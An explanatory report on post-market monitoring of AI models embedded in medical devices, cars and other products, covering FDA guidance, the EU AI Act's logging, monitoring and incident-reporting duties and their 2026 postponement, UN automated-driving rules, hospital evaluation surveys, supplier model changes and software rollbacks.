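US medical device manufacturers must investigate complaints and report serious injuries, whether or not a device contains AI. No general rule requires them to check whether a trained model is still accurate. The FDA can require this for a particular device, for instance as a condition of approval, but for most AI-enabled devices it only recommends monitoring.

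The recommendations come from the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It asks manufacturers seeking authorisation to describe how they will collect data after sale, detect changes in performance and release corrections. It also includes an example of a model card, which briefly summarises what a model does, what data trained it and how well it performed. The guidance is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and even a final version would not be binding. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which it will publish as resources permit.

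The FDA has finalised its guidance on updates, most recently in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, which discourages it from retraining a model that has started to drift. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release each change, and assesses the risks.

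A plan for the ultrasound model that traces the heart's pumping chamber might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new probe, provided that its readings stay within five percentage points of specialists' readings on a fixed set of test scans. If the retrained model failed that test, the manufacturer would have to keep the old one. The manufacturer would probably need a new application to have the model detect faulty valves as well. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change falls outside a plan. According to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals, an earlier version had already added a section on version control and on maintaining plans for devices on the market.

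These plans are optional, and they require manufacturers to test a model only when they want to change it. A model that nobody updates can lose accuracy for years without the manufacturer breaching its plan.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) reports that the agency wanted practical ways of "identifying and managing performance drift". *Request for public comment* (SDAHO, 2025) notes that the FDA's request came four days after the White House science office had asked which federal regulations hinder AI. The administration was therefore asking how to monitor these devices more closely while also looking for rules to remove. The FDA's request followed a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisers and created no new duty. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

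### Three duties in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone further on paper. Its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI component inside a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Three of the duties concern what happens afterwards:

- Logging. Under *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor the system.
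- Post-market monitoring, the maker's systematic collection of data on how a product behaves after sale. *Article 72*, in the European Commission's text, requires makers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.
- Incident reporting. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's text, gives makers 15 days to report a serious incident after they or the user become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

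The monitoring duty is the most promising of the three because it does not depend on a complaint. A maker that followed it conscientiously would have to check whether its sepsis model was missing two-thirds of cases, even if no doctor had reported a missed case. But Article 72 does not require hospitals to share patient outcomes, and without them the maker can measure little except the model's inputs and scores.

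The article also lets makers choose their own monitoring method. The original Act would have let the Commission impose a standard template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give companies more flexibility. As a result, results from different makers will be hard to compare. Tuttle and colleagues showed that a sepsis model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the method used to measure it. A company free to choose its method will probably pick a more favorable one.

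The logging duty is even vaguer. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, the records must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A log of each object's label and predicted path explained the Tempe crash, while a log of system faults would have been empty. The maker of a comparable product could argue that either log satisfies the article. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* objects that even detailed technical logs miss failures in how people work with the system. A sepsis model's log may show that it raised an alert at 03:00, but not whether a nurse saw it or thought responding was someone else's job.

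Makers and users must keep the logs for at least six months. That would often be long enough after a crash, when everyone knows something has happened, but it might not have been at Yakima, where more than a year passed before the second accident showed the cause of the first patient's burns.

Under the AI Act's reporting duty, the maker may not alter a system after a serious incident in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has told the authorities. For medical devices, though, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Injuries still go through the existing device-reporting system, where a model's typical failures are hard to recognise. The European Commission was due to publish guidance on reporting by August 2025 and published a draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template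 on serious AI incidents* (2025).

### When the European duties begin

The high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed this by a year because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also changed which products the Act covers directly.

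| Where the AI works | Source of the duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, lifts, toys | The AI Act itself, alongside existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | The Commission must write matching duties, including monitoring and incident reports, into the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Future vehicle and aviation rules must take account of the Act's technical requirements, which include logging but not post-market monitoring | No fixed date |
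| Listed sensitive uses outside product law, such as hiring | The AI Act itself | 2 December 2027 |

On a literal reading, the articles on monitoring and incident reporting have applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers a different chapter. But they apply only to makers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make an embedded component high-risk do not start until 2028, so in practice these duties do not yet apply to any embedded component. European device law already requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale, but it was not written with drift in mind.

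A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a device model before the start date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An ultrasound machine that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain exempt for a decade. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it also discourages major improvements to them, because these would trigger all the new duties at once.

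The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough, nor is improving convenience or performance. A model that decides which floor a lift should wait at would therefore not have a safety function. The definition still covers any component whose malfunction could endanger somebody, so the model could qualify that way. This second test matters most for hidden components, and the maker is the first to apply it. Toyota would presumably have described its throttle software as a way of controlling the engine, and Boeing did not treat MCAS as something that could bring an aircraft down.

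### Road vehicles

For cars, the main technical document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends two older standards, one on electronic faults and one on systems that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe. It covers the choice of training data, testing, the safety argument and measures during operation, including monitoring how a model performs in the field. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full standard, and it is voluntary, so a carmaker can ignore it unless a customer or regulator asks for it.

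In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved what will be binding requirements for self-driving cars. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, and monitor and report its performance on the road, according to UN News (2026). They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" and that the cars must store safety-relevant data.

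*Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) includes session records in which Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. This is sensible because Volkswagen showed that a company can program its software to cheat a published test, and no list of test scenes could include every way a person might cross a road with a bicycle. The weakness is that regulators will mostly judge evidence the manufacturer has selected. AECL also had a documented safety analysis, which would have passed an audit that checked only whether it existed.

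The requirements exist in two versions because countries belong to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU and Japan, an approved car can be sold across the participating countries. The United Nations (2026) sent its members the draft regulation at the end of July 2026, and it will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The second version is for members of the 1998 agreement, such as the United States and China, and binds each country only once that country writes it into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA has asked for public comments in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China told the forum that it was preparing its own, more detailed rules on the same basis.

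Neither version covers systems that need a supervising driver, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Neither would cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In the United States, the crash-reporting order remains the main source of information about such systems.

### What hospitals check

Under a 2016 US law, the FDA does not regulate some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can review the basis for the advice. The hospital may be the only party that compares this software's advice with what happened to patients.

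In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those that did had models from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Among the hospitals with models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had tested them for bias. So about a quarter of all the hospitals used models without reporting a local accuracy test, and more than a third without reporting a local bias test. Hospitals that built their own models or had more money were more likely to test, even though hospitals that buy models trained elsewhere have a greater need for local tests.

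Rates of evaluation were higher in the following year's survey. The US health department's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82 percent had evaluated it for accuracy and 74 percent for bias, and 79 percent had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. The size of the rise is uncertain because the two analyses may not have counted the same answers as an evaluation.

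Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a year-long study like Michigan's to a quick look at some scores before launch. A small hospital could answer yes in good faith after testing a model on too few cases to show much. The questions also concerned models connected to the patient-record system. A hospital's computer staff know about those, but they may not know which ultrasound machines, monitors or pumps contain a model, and so could not report whether those models had been tested.

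Evidence about manufacturers is thinner and comes more from their documents than from surveys. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 9 percent of the summaries mentioned a prospective study for monitoring the device after sale. Some companies surely monitor without mentioning it, since the summaries describe what convinced the FDA to authorise a device, not what the company did next. But the figure shows that a hospital comparing products can seldom learn from the public record whether anyone is monitoring them.

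### When the product maker does not hold the model

Toyota sold cars with a monitor chip whose code it had never received. A company that buys a trained model can be in a weaker position, because the model may change after the product ships. If the product sends its data to a supplier's server, the supplier can replace the model there without changing the product's own software, so checking the software's version number would not reveal the change.

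Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such a change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84 percent of the time, and the June version 51 percent. This does not show that the June version was worse overall, since a model can change how it responds to one style of question while improving elsewhere. But a product built and tested around the March answers would still have behaved differently in June. The researchers could make the comparison only because OpenAI offered each version under its own dated name.

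The AI Act is meant to settle who is responsible. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's text, a company that sells a product under its own name counts as the provider of any high-risk safety component in it, with all the provider's duties. The company's supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

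Article 25 does not list advance notice of model changes among the things the agreement must contain, so a product maker has to think of asking for it and have the bargaining power to get it. A small manufacturer of heart monitors may lack that power if its supplier is one of the largest technology companies. The rule also exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. This gap is less serious because a company that downloads an open model holds its own copy, which nobody else can change. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. A camera company may train a model on another company's base network and sell it to a parts supplier, which sells the finished unit to a carmaker. Each company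 needs information from the one before it, and one bad contract can stop that information from reaching the companies further along.

### When the operator does not know a model is there

Most 737 MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after it had caused a crash. Operators who don't know a component exists can't compare its output with other evidence, can't switch it off and won't mention it in a report. A doctor who doesn't know that software traced the heart's outline on an ultrasound scan will probably blame an odd reading on the patient or the person holding the probe, and any complaint will go to the wrong place.

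The FDA's draft guidance recommends that a device's labelling state that it contains AI and explain what the AI does. US rules for patient-record software went further. From January 2025, they required suppliers of certified systems to let users see what a predictive model was for, what data it was trained on and how it had been tested. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping those requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

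Telling drivers about every model in a new car would not help them, because there may be dozens and they would not remember the notices. Pilots needed to know about MCAS because it could move the aircraft's nose and because they were its backup. By the same reasoning, operators need to know about any component that can act without a command or whose mistakes they are expected to catch. Mechanics and hospital engineers need the complete list of models.

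### Inventories, fixed versions and rollbacks

Since March 2023, US manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists every commercial and open-source software component. The list is meant to help hospitals work out which devices are affected when someone finds a security flaw in a widely used component. The requirement does not cover an AI model's weights or training data, but the common file formats for these lists now have fields for them.

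A useful entry for an embedded model would record the supplier, the version, the products that contain it, the conditions its training data covered and the threshold at which it raises an alert. It would also include a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mechanic can check in seconds whether two cars run the same model. This check doesn't work for a model on a supplier's server, so the product maker has to rely on the contract or regularly send the server questions with known answers.

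With versions fixed and recorded, a company can release an update in stages. It updates a small group of products first, watches them, and updates the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The last remedy is a rollback, which restores the previous version.

According to the recall report Tesla filed with NHTSA, the company sent a new version of its driving software to a test group of 11,704 cars on 23 October 2021. Within a day, drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. A communication fault between two chips had made the neural networks that process video run irregularly, so the software miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles. Tesla withdrew the update within hours and started sending out a corrected version on 25 October. By 29 October, all but 17 cars had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

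The case is good evidence that the method works for frequent, obvious faults. If a fault affects one car in a thousand each day, a group of 11,704 cars will show about 12 cases on the first day. The method would do little to catch the rare throttle defect in the earlier calculation, which occurred once per 100,000 cars a year. The group accumulates about 975 car-years in a month, so the chance of seeing even one case in that time would be about 1 in 100. The drivers had also volunteered and were looking for problems, unlike ordinary car owners or staff on a hospital ward.

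A rollback can happen months after release, so unlike a staged release, it also works for rare faults. Airlines could remove the suspect software from thousands of A320s within days because they knew which version each aircraft carried and still had the previous one. In doing so, they gave up whatever the new version had improved. With a trained model, the old version may also no longer fit if conditions have changed since it was trained.

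UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, makes some of this compulsory. A manufacturer must keep track of software versions that affect a car's approval and identify which vehicles an update is for. If an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state. This requirement covers only installation failures, so if a new model installs correctly but misses more pedestrians than its predecessor, someone has to notice the difference before anyone will consider reversing the update.

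### The case against heavier duties

The strongest evidence on cost comes from the EU's decision to postpone its own rules. Its lawmakers wrote in the 2026 amendments that delays in standards and national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. They also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system. The concern for small firms is reasonable because monitoring has a large fixed cost. Suppose a proper yearly study of a device costs $500,000. That is $500 per hospital if 1,000 hospitals use the device, but $50,000 per hospital if only ten do, and a small company with a good product might give up.

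Delaying an update can also lead to deaths. Suppose a model that reads scans misses 10 percent of tumours, its maker has an update that misses 5 percent, and the model is used on 1,000 patients with tumours a month. A three-month review before release would mean 150 more missed tumours. This is a good argument for agreeing changes in advance, as the FDA now does, but a weaker one against monitoring, which happens while the product is in use and delays nothing. The example also assumes that the maker's 5 percent figure is right, and Epic's first sepsis model performed worse at Michigan than Epic had reported.

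The objection that nobody reads the reports is harder to answer. The FDA receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 80 people, not counting any investigation. NHTSA's staff do read every complaint, but they receive far fewer. If the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leads cautious companies to report everything, the useful reports will be harder to find. A company may also write a monitoring plan, file it with its application and never open it again.

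These objections are stronger for some duties than for others. Frequent reports and repeated approvals take up the time of skilled people on both sides, while an inventory, a stored copy of each version and a log that survives a crash mostly take up disk space. But stored records help only if someone has reason to ask for them and the company has organised them well enough to answer, which was a problem with Tesla's data on FSD crashes.
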